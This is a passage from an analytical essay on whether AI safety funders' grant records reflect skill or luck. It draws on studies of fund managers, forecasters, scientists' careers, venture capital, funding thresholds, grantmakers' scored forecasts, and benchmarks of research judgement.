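An earlier study by Kosowski and colleagues (2006) found much more skill, but it simulated each fund separately. When Harvey and Liu tested that method on artificial data, where they knew which funds were skilled, it often detected skill where there was none. Their corrected versions of the Fama and French test give an answer between those of the two studies. Experts have disagreed for years about how much skill there is, even with monthly results from thousands of funds, partly because they resample the data differently.

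This method requires many people with many scored results each, including the failures. Fund companies often start funds privately and open only the successful ones to the public, so Fama and French counted a fund only after it had reached $5 million in assets. AI safety funders publish lists of grants, but these lists don't show how the grants turned out. Manifund's regrantors are the closest thing in the field to a population of fund managers, but even if someone scored all 234 grants Manifund made in 2025, each regrantor would have a very short record.

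### Checking whether success lasts

Luck in one year should not carry over to the next, so if the same people keep ranking near the top, they probably have a lasting advantage. The Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led, asked thousands of volunteers to forecast world events in a tournament that began in 2011. Each year, it named the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters". In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70% of them were still in the top 2% a year later. If luck alone had determined the rankings, about 2% would have stayed there.

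This is some of the best evidence that some people can judge uncertain events better than others. But the project also teamed superforecasters with one another, so they had better colleagues in their second year than other forecasters did, which may explain some of their continued success.

A lack of persistence is harder to interpret. Fama and French criticise persistence tests of mutual funds for ranking funds over short periods, when luck mostly determines which funds come first. If a fund's record deserves a weight of only 12%, past winners will on average keep about an eighth of their lead, which a test can easily miss.

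The best-known study of persistence in scientists' success is *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, by Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016). They measured a paper's impact by its citations ten years after publication, and found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire. Most scientists publish their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but this is because of how many papers they write in those years. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's papers, the timing of the most cited paper looked the same as in the real data.

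This might suggest that success in science is entirely luck. Sinatra and colleagues tested that idea with a model in which every paper by every scientist draws its impact from the same distribution, so that scientists differ only in how much they publish. The model correctly made the timing of the best paper random, but it got other things wrong. In the real data, the papers with the very highest impact came from scientists whose other papers also did well. They therefore added a personal factor:

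impact = Q × p

Here p is the potential of a particular project, which is luck, and Q is a number that stays the same throughout a scientist's career. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log Q + log p. The estimates showed no correlation between the two terms, so their variances add, as they did for baseball teams. The estimated variance was 0.93 for log p and 0.21 for log Q.

In a single paper, the personal factor accounts for 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93), or 18%, of the variance in log impact. Averaging over ten papers divides the variance of luck by ten, which raises the personal factor's share to 69%. One famous paper is therefore weak evidence about its author, but ten papers are fairly good evidence. A scientist whose log Q is one standard deviation above average gets about 1.6 times the usual citations for a given project, while a project that is one standard deviation luckier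 than average gets about 2.6 times the usual citations.

Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as the ability to make use of available knowledge. Taken literally, their model leaves no room for skill at choosing problems, because it assumes that all scientists draw their projects from the same distribution and differ only in what they make of them. But the data can't be used to distinguish the two abilities. Someone who always picked projects with twice the usual potential would have the same citations as someone who doubled the impact of ordinary projects, and both would have a high Q. The data also don't show whether Q is an ability at all. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026), which extends this research to software developers, notes, as Sinatra and colleagues had, that the model is mathematically unchanged if Q reflects a scientist's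 education or institution.

Other critics doubt that citations and sales measure quality. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019) extended the model to films, music and books in *Success and luck in creative careers*. *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020) replied that a high Q is more like a talent for marketing than a talent for making better work. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that talent may not be needed to explain the results for scientists. It builds on evidence from misprints that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists, which would let a paper become famous largely by chance. The article accepts that the simplest model of this copying does not fit the careers that Sinatra and colleagues studied, but it presents an upgraded version that could explain them.

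Despite these criticisms, a funder can still expect a scientist with many highly cited papers to write more of them. But the funder cannot conclude from this record that the scientist chooses better problems than others would with the same reputation, colleagues and equipment.

Q may also change over time. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) keeps most of the model but lets a person's typical impact vary within a career, because people's best works tend to come close together. Sinatra and colleagues had found no rise in citations before or after a scientist's top paper, though they said a different measure might reveal one. If hot streaks are real, a funder who backs someone after two excellent years may be paying for a period that has already ended.

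Testing for persistence in AI safety research requires scoring the same people's results in at least two separate periods. This is feasible for forecasts but harder for research, because the ten-year citation counts that Sinatra and colleagues used exist only for papers published by 2016, which excludes most of the field. A shorter window would include more papers, but safety researchers mostly cite one another, so the counts would partly reflect who is well known in a small community.

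### When early success brings better opportunities

Venture capital is probably a closer parallel to research funding than mutual funds are, because a few large successes matter most and investors cannot buy whatever they like. Earlier researchers found a correlation of nearly 0.7 between a venture capital firm's returns on one fund and on the next, while mutual fund returns showed almost no persistence. People usually attributed this to some firms being better at picking companies or helping them grow.

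Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2020), in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, tested this explanation on individual investments. According to IESE (2019), Samila's business school, they used 46,013 investments made between 1961 and 2008. About one in five of the companies went public, which is the most profitable outcome for an investor. A firm with one more such success among its first ten investments had a success rate 1.6 percentage points higher on all its later investments. Its initial lead of ten points had shrunk to 1.6, which still meant about 8% more successes than the average firm had.

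About half of this advantage came from where and when the firms invested. A firm that backed software companies in California in a good year did well, and so did most of its competitors there. To find out whether the rest came from picking good companies, Nanda and colleagues predicted each firm's early success from how well other firms had done in the same industry, state, year and stage of investment. This prediction leaves out the firm's own ability to choose and nurture companies. The early success predicted this way was followed by as much later success as early success in general.

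When the successful firms moved into industries and regions where they had not invested before, they chose no better than other firms, which suggests that they were not especially good at spotting promising ones. After an early success, they invested alongside larger groups of investors and at later stages, when it is easier to see which companies will do well. Once Nanda and colleagues adjusted for these changes, most of the remaining persistence disappeared.

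They conclude that early success, even when it comes from luck, brings access to better deals. Entrepreneurs cannot easily tell which investors are good, so they rely on reputation. An earlier study found that they accept lower valuations from prestigious firms. Other investors also invite successful firms to join their deals. Buyers of public shares have no such advantage, because anyone who pays the price can buy. This may be why success lasts so much longer in venture capital. Chris Dixon, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has estimated that picking accounts for about 10% of success in his business, and that finding deals and getting entrepreneurs to choose the firm account for the rest.

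The evidence is mixed. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf, which found large and lasting differences between partners at the same firm. The firm's reputation cannot explain these differences, but a partner's own reputation and contacts might, and the study did not separate those from skill.

If successful venture capital firms get better deals, it makes sense to invest in them whether or not they are skilled, and a donor could choose a well-connected safety funder for the same reason. The difference between skill and access matters to someone who wants to learn from the funder's judgment, or to decide whether a less famous grantmaker would do as well with the same applications. Telling the two apart would take records of the projects each funder could have supported, including those it turned down and those that went to someone else. Nanda and colleagues had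 to infer venture capital firms' access from the deals the firms made, and anyone using public grant lists in AI safety would face the same problem.

### Comparing applicants on either side of a funding line

If early luck can create later success, grant competitions offer a way to estimate how much, because the last applicant to win money and the first to miss out are often almost equally good. Any large difference between them afterwards is probably due to the grant.

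*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) applied this idea to a Dutch programme that gives recent PhD graduates up to €250,000. The "Matthew effect" is the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the tendency of recognition to go to those who already have it. The funder ranks applicants by score and funds everyone above a line. Of those just above the line, 26% later won a grant for mid-career researchers, compared with 10% of those just below. No other pair of neighbouring groups in the ranking differed significantly, so a gradual increase in ability with rank does not explain the jump.

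After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, not counting the first grant. Of the winners, 28% had become full professors, compared with 19% of the losers. Yet winning made no visible difference to their publications or citations. Someone looking only at their funding records would have thought the winners were much better researchers.

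Part of the gap arose because only 40% of the early losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the early winners. But early winners who applied also succeeded more often. Dividing the share who won the mid-career grant by the share who applied gives a success rate of about 44% for early winners and 25% for early losers. Bol and colleagues suggest that the earlier award impressed reviewers, or that the first grant gave its holders time to write better proposals.

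Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America, with 109,624 applications. Across all applicants, 26% of those who won an early grant later won another, compared with 15% of those who did not. Among applicants close to the line, the figures were 20% and 18%. They estimate that the early grant caused about 3 points of the 11-point difference across all applicants, and that differences between the applicants explain the rest. The estimate near the line is uncertain, with about a 9% chance that the true effect is zero or negative.

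The two studies agree that early success helps but disagree about how much. In the larger study, Traag and colleagues also attribute the effect to winners applying more often, and they found no sign that reviewers favoured past winners. Most of the funders they studied had no strict cut-off, so they had to estimate one, and they could not follow applicants who went to a different funder. Even so, their results are a reason not to treat the Dutch gap of 16 points as typical. In most of these programmes, a researcher's record of winning grants seems to reflect the researcher, or at least what reviewers like, more than the Dutch results suggested.

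A narrow failure might even make people better. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, compared young scientists who just won or just missed a grant from the US National Institutes of Health. Those who missed were more likely to leave the system, but those who stayed went on to write papers with more impact than the winners did. Because the weakest losers might have been the ones who left, the researchers removed enough of the least cited winners that the same share of each group remained. The losers' papers still had more impact.

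In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag and colleagues doubt that this correction is enough. If losers apply again only when their recent work has gone well, while winners apply again regardless, the losers who return will look better even if failure taught them nothing. In their data, losers who reapplied did have more highly cited work between applications, but the difference disappeared when the analysis included everyone who had first applied, even those who never came back. One of the study's public reviewers goes further and says that a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund, seems to account for the whole setback effect. Stories of safety researchers who succeeded after early rejections are subject to the same selection effect.

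A near-threshold study can only describe people near the threshold. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, used a method that does not depend on a threshold to ask whether early grants affect men and women differently. They studied 814 finalists in competitions at Britain's Medical Research Council, and weighted them so that winners and losers matched on age, earlier publications, previous funding and other recorded characteristics. The winners later brought in more research money but did not publish more or receive more citations overall, although women who won were cited more than women who lost. Weighting cannot correct for anything the panel noticed but the data left out, such as an excellent interview, so this is weaker evidence about cause than a comparison near the threshold. Like the Dutch study, it suggests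 that winning money leads to more money without a general improvement in published work.

An early grant can make later grants more likely by keeping a group in the field long enough to apply for them, so later funding is an imperfect proxy for success in AI safety. For example, Manifund cites a later $160 million grant as evidence that its regrantors were right to back Timaeus. That grant is still evidence of good judgment, but weaker evidence than if the second funder's decision had been independent of the first.

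To study this properly in AI safety, a funder would need to score its applications, keep the scores, and follow both the applicants it rejected and those it funded. It would also need many applicants. With the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power as before, detecting a gap as large as the Dutch one (26% against 10%) takes about 70 applicants on each side of the funding line. Detecting a gap between 20% and 18% takes almost 4,800 on each side, while Coefficient Giving made an estimated 226 AI safety grants in all of 2025.

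## How often do safety grants succeed, and can funders tell in advance?

A funder that wants to know whether it chooses well should first find out how often grants like its own succeed. One of the few published figures for AI safety comes from *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), which rated 23 grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations and made mostly small grants, many of them to people working on AI safety. By the time of the review, grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done such a review.

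He searched for each grantee on Google and on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where many safety researchers post their work, and rated the grant based on what he found. He consulted few other people and aimed for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
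| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left five more grants, worth $195,000, unrated because of a perceived conflict of interest.

Sempere published only two of his ratings. One was for a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Sempere rated it more successful than expected because Miles's videos went from about 20,000 views each to an average of 107,000 for the nine he made after the grant. He added that the grant's real value probably depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which is hard to measure. The other grant gave $50,000 to a community centre in Moscow, which was still running. He rated it as successful as expected, relying largely on the organiser's own account.

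Neither of these is a research project, and the 23 grants are a mixed comparison class. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists and explains that round's 21 grants, which include a biosecurity summit and a forecasting website as well as four individuals doing technical AI safety research. Outsiders cannot tell whether the four researchers did better or worse than the rest, because Sempere kept the other ratings private. He did so because the ratings were speculative and he did not want to embarrass people who had taken sensible risks.

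### How the denominator changes the answer

If a success is a grant that did at least as well as expected, there were 11. The hit rate depends on what we divide them by:

| What the rate covers | Successes | Total | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants with enough information | 11 | 17 | 65% |
| Grants in Sempere's table | 11 | 23 | 48% |
| All grants, including the five he left unrated | 11 | 28 | 39% |
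| Money in Sempere's table | $325,750 | $803,650 | 41% |
| All money, including the unrated grants | $325,750 | $998,650 | 33% |

Sempere gives "a 30 to 40% success rate", which is lower than the 48% in his table. Counting the five unrated grants as failures would give a success rate of 39% by number of grants and 33% by money, but he does not say that he did this.

The best denominator depends on how the grants Sempere knew little about turned out. He was at first inclined to treat them as failures, but when he followed some of them up, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The 48% is therefore probably too low. The 65% is right only if these grants succeeded as often as the others, which seems optimistic, because people whose projects go well have more reason to publish. If all 11 grants without a rating succeeded, the hit rate would be 79%. Chance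 adds more uncertainty. Even if 48% is exactly right for these 23 grants, a 95% confidence interval for the fund's underlying hit rate runs from about 29% to 67%.

Funders can also lose track of results. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a grant programme for many causes, and its author had funded a project that repeats recent psychology studies to see whether they hold up. While preparing *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* in 2025, he discovered that the project had been running for years and had completed 11 replications. He also could not decide whether another grant had succeeded. Its recipient had campaigned for a new voting system in Seattle. The proposal failed, but the city council had put a rival reform on the ballot, apparently to sabotage it, and the rival narrowly passed.

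The success rate depends as much on how success is defined as on which grants are counted. Only 6 of Sempere's 23 grants (26%) did better than expected, and a funder with low expectations can easily meet them.

Sempere's figures are also dated. The Long-Term Future Fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), by its departing chair. She had stopped requiring detailed public reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. By the time the managers decided to close the fund in 2026, it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which ran it. Sempere's review covers less than 3% of those grants, and the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives no hit rate for the rest.

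### Which applicants did better

Sempere noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better. He suggests that they start on a line of work without pay, show that they can do it, and get funding later. He gives no figures for this, and his method may exaggerate the difference, because a quick search is more likely to find the work of someone already well known. Still, a funder can see an applicant's experience before deciding, so it is at least a usable predictor. But a funder who relied on it heavily would turn away people who cannot afford to work for free.

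Astral Codex Ten found something similar after spending about $3 million over two rounds. Its author reported with disappointment that people with recognised credentials usually did better than small start-ups. He also writes that whenever he had liked an idea but could not see how it would produce useful results, the doubt almost always proved correct. This is weaker evidence of foresight than written, scored predictions would be, because he was recalling his doubts after he knew the results, and doubts are easier to remember when a project has disappointed.

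Applicants list their experience and credentials on the application form, so every competing funder can use them. A funder that relies on them may therefore have a high hit rate without any special skill.

Funders sometimes back a person whose idea they doubt. In 2019 Oliver Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a PhD student working on "impact measures", ways to stop an AI system from changing its surroundings more than it should. Habryka thought the work was very unlikely to produce much progress on the central problems. He recommended the grant because he admired how Turner worked and because researchers he trusted were more optimistic about the idea. If impact measures had led nowhere, Habryka would have been right about the idea and might still have been right about Turner. Credit for foreseeing a success would belong mostly to the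 researchers he consulted.

Habryka also wrote that he was probably least confident about a $10,000 grant for self-study. Comparing such remarks with Sempere's ratings would show whether the managers' confidence predicted results, but only people who have seen the private ratings could make the comparison.

### What happened when a funder recorded its forecasts

*Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reported that staff at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had recently started to make probabilistic forecasts about grants, though "without putting much effort into ensuring their later measurability".

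*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports how the forecasts turned out. Staff who recommend a grant can attach predictions to the internal write-up, each with a probability and a deadline. One prediction was that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by 2018 (70%), and another was that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years (75%). By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready for scoring. Staff had marked 382 of these as true and 361 as false, and the other 602 had no verdict.

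The 743 scored predictions had a Brier score of 0.217. In a talk that June, Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, split this into calibration error, resolution and a term that depends only on the base rate:

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

The last term is the score someone would get by always stating the base rate. Since 51% of the predictions came true, that score is 0.51 × 0.49, or 0.250. The calibration error of 0.004 is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Its square root is 0.06, so the two typically differed by about 6 percentage points. The staff's resolution was 0.037, which is 15% of the 0.250 they would have achieved by perfectly separating the events that happened from those that did not.

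To see what a resolution of 0.037 means, suppose the staff had sorted all their predictions into two equal piles, one likelier and one less likely. Resolution is the average squared distance between each pile's success rate and the overall 51%, so each pile's rate would be about 19 percentage points (the square root of 0.037) from the overall rate. About 71% of the likelier pile would come true, and 32% of the other. The staff could therefore tell likelier events from less likely ones to some extent, but guessing that everything in the likelier pile would happen and nothing in the other would still be wrong about three times in ten.

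Perfect calibration would have improved the staff's score only from 0.217 to 0.213. Calibration alone also gives a funder no basis for choosing one grant over another.

The staff mostly erred towards overconfidence. Events they gave less than a 10% chance had an average forecast of 6% but happened 12% of the time. Events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of these. When a reader pointed out the pattern, Open Philanthropy replied with a regression in which events happened 7.7 to 10 points more often for each 10-point rise in the stated probability. Moving the forecasts a little towards the base rate would therefore probably have improved them, just as shrinkage improves estimates of batting averages.

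### Why resolution was low

One explanation is that the staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. Muehlhauser thinks that people can become well calibrated through reflection and training, but that good resolution requires gathering information about the subject. For comparison, untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project scored 0.21, and users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, had a collective score of 0.150. However, both groups answered different questions from Open Philanthropy's staff and could revise their forecasts, which the staff never did. Prieto did not see the staff become more accurate over time.

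Resolution may also be low because all the predictions concern grants that Open Philanthropy had already approved. If its staff are good at rejecting weak proposals, these scores will not reflect it. Similarly, a university that admits only excellent students may find that entrance marks barely predict who does best, even if the marks were very useful for deciding whom to admit. Low resolution among approved grants is therefore weak evidence that the staff chose them badly.

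The predictions also don't measure a grant's value, because hiring an analyst on time and making an important discovery each count as one prediction. As Prieto said in his talk, an event's probability is unrelated to its importance.

Several things could make the score misleading:

- The same person usually wrote a prediction and later scored it, and could choose easy questions or read an ambiguous result favourably without meaning to.
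- The unscored predictions may differ from the scored ones, since many concern grants that were still running and might be renewed.
- Each write-up contained three to eight predictions, which probably tended to succeed or fail together. With five per grant and a correlation of 0.3, the 743 would carry only as much information as about 340 independent ones.
- Prieto pooled all of Open Philanthropy's cause areas, which range from farm animal welfare to pandemics. A quarter of the areas did no better than someone who always said 50%, and he does not say whether AI safety was among them.

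GiveWell, which mainly funds global health programmes, found a similar pattern in a field where the evidence is usually much better. It had made 660 forecasts about its grants from 2021 to 2023, and 198 had resolved. According to GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), its researchers were slightly too pessimistic about events they thought unlikely and slightly too optimistic about those they thought likely. For example, events given a 10% to 20% chance had an average forecast of 17% but happened 25% of the time. Events with higher forecasts happened more often, so the forecasts had some resolution, but GiveWell does not report a Brier score to compare with Open Philanthropy's.

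GiveWell's researchers were also too optimistic about timelines, including their own. In January 2022 they gave a 60% chance that their best estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023. When April came, they had too little new data to update the estimate, so they could not score the forecast.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was smaller and slower when it earned its score. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, but does not report how often the grants succeed. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve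 $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety.

If Muehlhauser is right that resolution takes time and information, faster decisions could reduce it. But a grantmaker who already knows a field well may learn little from a longer investigation. We can't tell from Prieto's figures whether faster decisions reduce resolution, because he did not compare quick forecasts with careful ones.

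### What would count against a hits-based funder?

Hits-based funders can accept all these figures and still defend their records, because they expect most grants to fail. EA Funds tells donors that "most grants will return little or nothing" from the Transformative AI Fund, its successor to the Long-Term Future Fund. Making risky grants can be a sound strategy, but without further detail, funders can use it to excuse almost any result. Sempere was disappointed by a hit rate of 30 to 40%, then suggested that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Another reader of the same ratings thought the fund had taken too little risk.

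In its 2016 essay on hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy expected that outsiders would often think it overconfident and underinformed, and accepted a real risk that they would be right. It said it would distinguish its approach from arrogance by admitting uncertainty, studying the arguments against its ideas and treating people honestly. These are good standards of conduct, but a funder could meet all of them and still never fund a major success.

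To make the defence testable, a funder has to say in advance what counts as a hit and how often it expects one. A long run without hits is then evidence against the defence. If one grant in ten should be a hit, the chance of 20 independent grants without one is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so such a run would be unlucky but not surprising. After 29 grants, the chance falls below 5%. The table shows how long other claims would take to test for a funder that makes 89 grants a year. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large safety funder, made that many in 2025.

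| Claimed share of hits | Grants without a hit before the chance falls below 5% | Time at 89 grants a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 4 months |
| 5% | 59 | 8 months |
| 1% | 299 | 3 years and 4 months |

The funder would then have to wait for the results, which may take years. But the Long-Term Future Fund's 820 grants were more than enough for such a test. If the true hit rate were 1%, we would expect about eight hits, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 3,800. In 2023 the fund's departing chair named seven public grantees that stood out to her as "great", including Robert Miles and a training programme for safety researchers. Seven is close to the eight expected at a 1% rate, but she chose them in hindsight, did not present them as a complete list, and had helped to run the fund.

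It would be harder to show that the managers were better than others at finding hits, because the fund's whole record was only just long enough to tell a 2% hit rate from a 1% rate. Its managers also changed repeatedly. When the fund closed, its head said a new team should not inherit its name, because he thought the track record mostly reflected "particular people's judgement". If he is right, each manager has a separate and much shorter record.

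### Counting value instead of hits

A funder can have plenty of hits and still do less good than it would have with safer grants. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, worried that hits-based giving with poor selection might amount to giving at random. He offered $1,500, later raised to $2,000, to anyone who would test this. The plan was to pick four grants from each of ten large foundations, five that make risky bets and five that prefer proven programmes, and have people rank the 40 grants without knowing who had made them. The project ended in 2017 because most of the large foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the others' records typically began after 2000.

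Astral Codex Ten roughly estimated the value of its own grants. Start-ups that came out of them were worth about $50 million, and an investor who backs companies that early usually gets about 5%, or $2.5 million in this case. Only about a fifth of the grants went to such projects. If the charitable projects did equally well, they were worth another $10 million, compared with a total cost of $3 million. Astral Codex Ten treats this only as a sanity check. Much of the start-up value came from one company, and the charitable projects have no market price to show whether they did equally well.

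Manifund has reviewed its regrantors' grants, but mostly selected ones. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025) discusses three of Richardson's favourite grants and three he thought fit the programme less well. He mainly asked whether the money had reached new projects that larger funders might miss. One favourite paid for an overview of AI safety research, which got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the previous edition. Richardson wrote that he would have endorsed the grant even if he had known this in advance. That is a sensible way to avoid outcome bias, but we cannot estimate a success rate from six hand-picked grants.

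Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calculates a return on its grant to Timaeus, as if the research group were a company. Donors gave Timaeus $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 from the regrantors. Coefficient Giving later granted $160 million to the merged organisation, and Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million, which is 53 times what donors gave in 2023. By this reckoning, the regrantors' stake has grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the whole programme has cost.

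The conclusion depends on giving Timaeus 20% of the credit. If it deserves less than about 14%, its grant no longer repays the programme. A more serious problem is that the $160 million is money to be spent on research, whereas a company's value is what its owners could sell it for. Manifund's calculated return will therefore still be 53 even if the research turns out to be useless.

A funder that can recognise likely hits should give them more money. The seven recipients on Manifund's list of its top hits received about $741,000 in total, an average of $106,000 each. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* reports $5.1 million for 201 projects in total, which leaves an average of about $22,000 for each of the others. We would expect this difference if the regrantors had some foresight. However, large grants also help projects succeed. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour,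 received the most of the seven, $335,000, but it already had $2 million from other funders. The size of a grant is also a poor measure of confidence. One regrantor gave only $7,200 to Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, because that was enough to pay for five weeks of his time.

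## Can researchers tell in advance which ideas will work?

Funders make few bets and wait years for the results. Several research groups have avoided this problem by testing people and AI models on small choices whose results are already known or take only hours to get. One person can then make dozens of bets in a day, and everyone faces the same ones. Most of these groups mainly wanted to know whether AI could choose experiments well, but some also tested human experts.

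### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods compared in the same conference paper, such as two ways of bypassing a chatbot's safety training. A judge read a description of each method, without the results, and predicted which one did better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

The human judges were 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics. About two thirds had published on their topic. They judged 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each. The majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 of the 45, or 48.9%, no better than tossing a coin. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it search older papers. It was right on 29 pairs, or 64.4%.

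With 45 pairs, a coin-tosser's score has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 45) = 0.075, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.075, or about 15 percentage points. The true accuracy of the experts' majority on such pairs could be anywhere from 34% to 64%. Picking the better of two ideas 60% of the time would be a valuable skill, and this test can't rule out that the experts have it.

The trained model's score is harder to explain by luck, because random guessing would get 29 or more pairs right only about 4% of the time. But the gap between 22 and 29 is only about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two sets of answers as independent, so these pairs alone don't show that the model is better than the experts. The model's 77% accuracy on all 1,585 test pairs, most of which no expert judged, is better evidence for it. The model was also right on 21 of 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas,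 and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

Wen and colleagues also report a human score of 60% for the best expert on each topic. They call it a ceiling because they picked those experts by their results on the same 45 pairs. If all 25 experts had tossed coins, and each topic had nine pairs, each expert would get 4.5 pairs right on average, but the best of the five on a topic would average 6.2, or 69%, by luck alone. The real experts' answers overlapped somewhat, which narrows the gap between the best and the rest, but a score of 60% is still no sign of foresight. Those five experts would have to be tested on new pairs to find out whether they really were better.

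The test was also harder than many real choices. Both methods in a pair were good enough for a paper to include, so the judges never saw the hopeless ideas that experts may be good at rejecting. Open Philanthropy's forecasts had the same limitation because they covered only approved grants. Nine minutes is also much less time than a researcher would normally spend before committing months to a project. But the experts had at least one bad habit, often choosing the more mathematically complex method when it was the worse one.

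### When experts agree

Wen and colleagues could check the answers against the results in the papers. Proposals for AI safety research rarely have results to check against, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses the preferences of experienced safety researchers as the standard. Its benchmark, built at Anthropic, tests whether AI models prefer the same proposals as the researchers.

Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, spending about six minutes on it. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not been part of that researcher's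 discussion.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Two researchers who read the same proposals independently agreed about half the time, as expected by chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, but it seems to have made strong confidence more informative, since the 68% covers only judgments that a researcher felt sure of after discussion. Those were about a fifth of the comparisons.

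For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only these confident judgments, and only where the researcher had scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and other researchers agreed with the original preference 77% of the time. That figure could have been anywhere from 70% to 82% if the team had dropped different pairs to meet the limit. One researcher supplied about 40% of the preferences. Because the benchmark includes only pairs where a researcher saw a large difference and was sure of it, a funder shouldn't expect as much agreement on an ordinary choice between two applications.

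The best of the 19 AI models tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. If all 19 models had guessed at random, we would expect the best score to be about 60% too. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, which is weak evidence that its result wasn't only luck.

All of these figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, because nobody carried out any of the 135 proposals. When two researchers disagree about which of two proposals is better, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy on those pairs is 50%. If they agree on 77% of pairs, their average accuracy overall can be as high as 77% + 11.5% = 88.5%, if they are right whenever they agree, or as low as 11.5%, if they are wrong whenever they agree. Agreement of 53% limits their average accuracy to 76.5%. Low agreement therefore proves that researchers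 can't all be judging well, but high agreement does little to show that they are.

If the researchers' mistakes were independent, 77% agreement would imply that each was right about 87% of the time. But safety researchers read the same papers, and these ten all came from one fellowship programme and one research centre. They could easily all favour a type of project that turns out to be useless.

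Wen and colleagues' experts may have had such a shared error. Each expert agreed with the majority of their group of five 75.1% of the time, and that majority was right on less than half of the pairs. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards the majority. At 75.1%, two experts picked at random agreed on between 55% and 63% of the pairs. The experts apparently shared some ideas about what makes a method promising, but those ideas did not visibly help them.

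Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model classify 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on new cases. Experiments could settle many of these disagreements, but not the 21% in which the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In another 17%, one of the researchers had misread the proposal.

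### What happens when someone carries out the ideas

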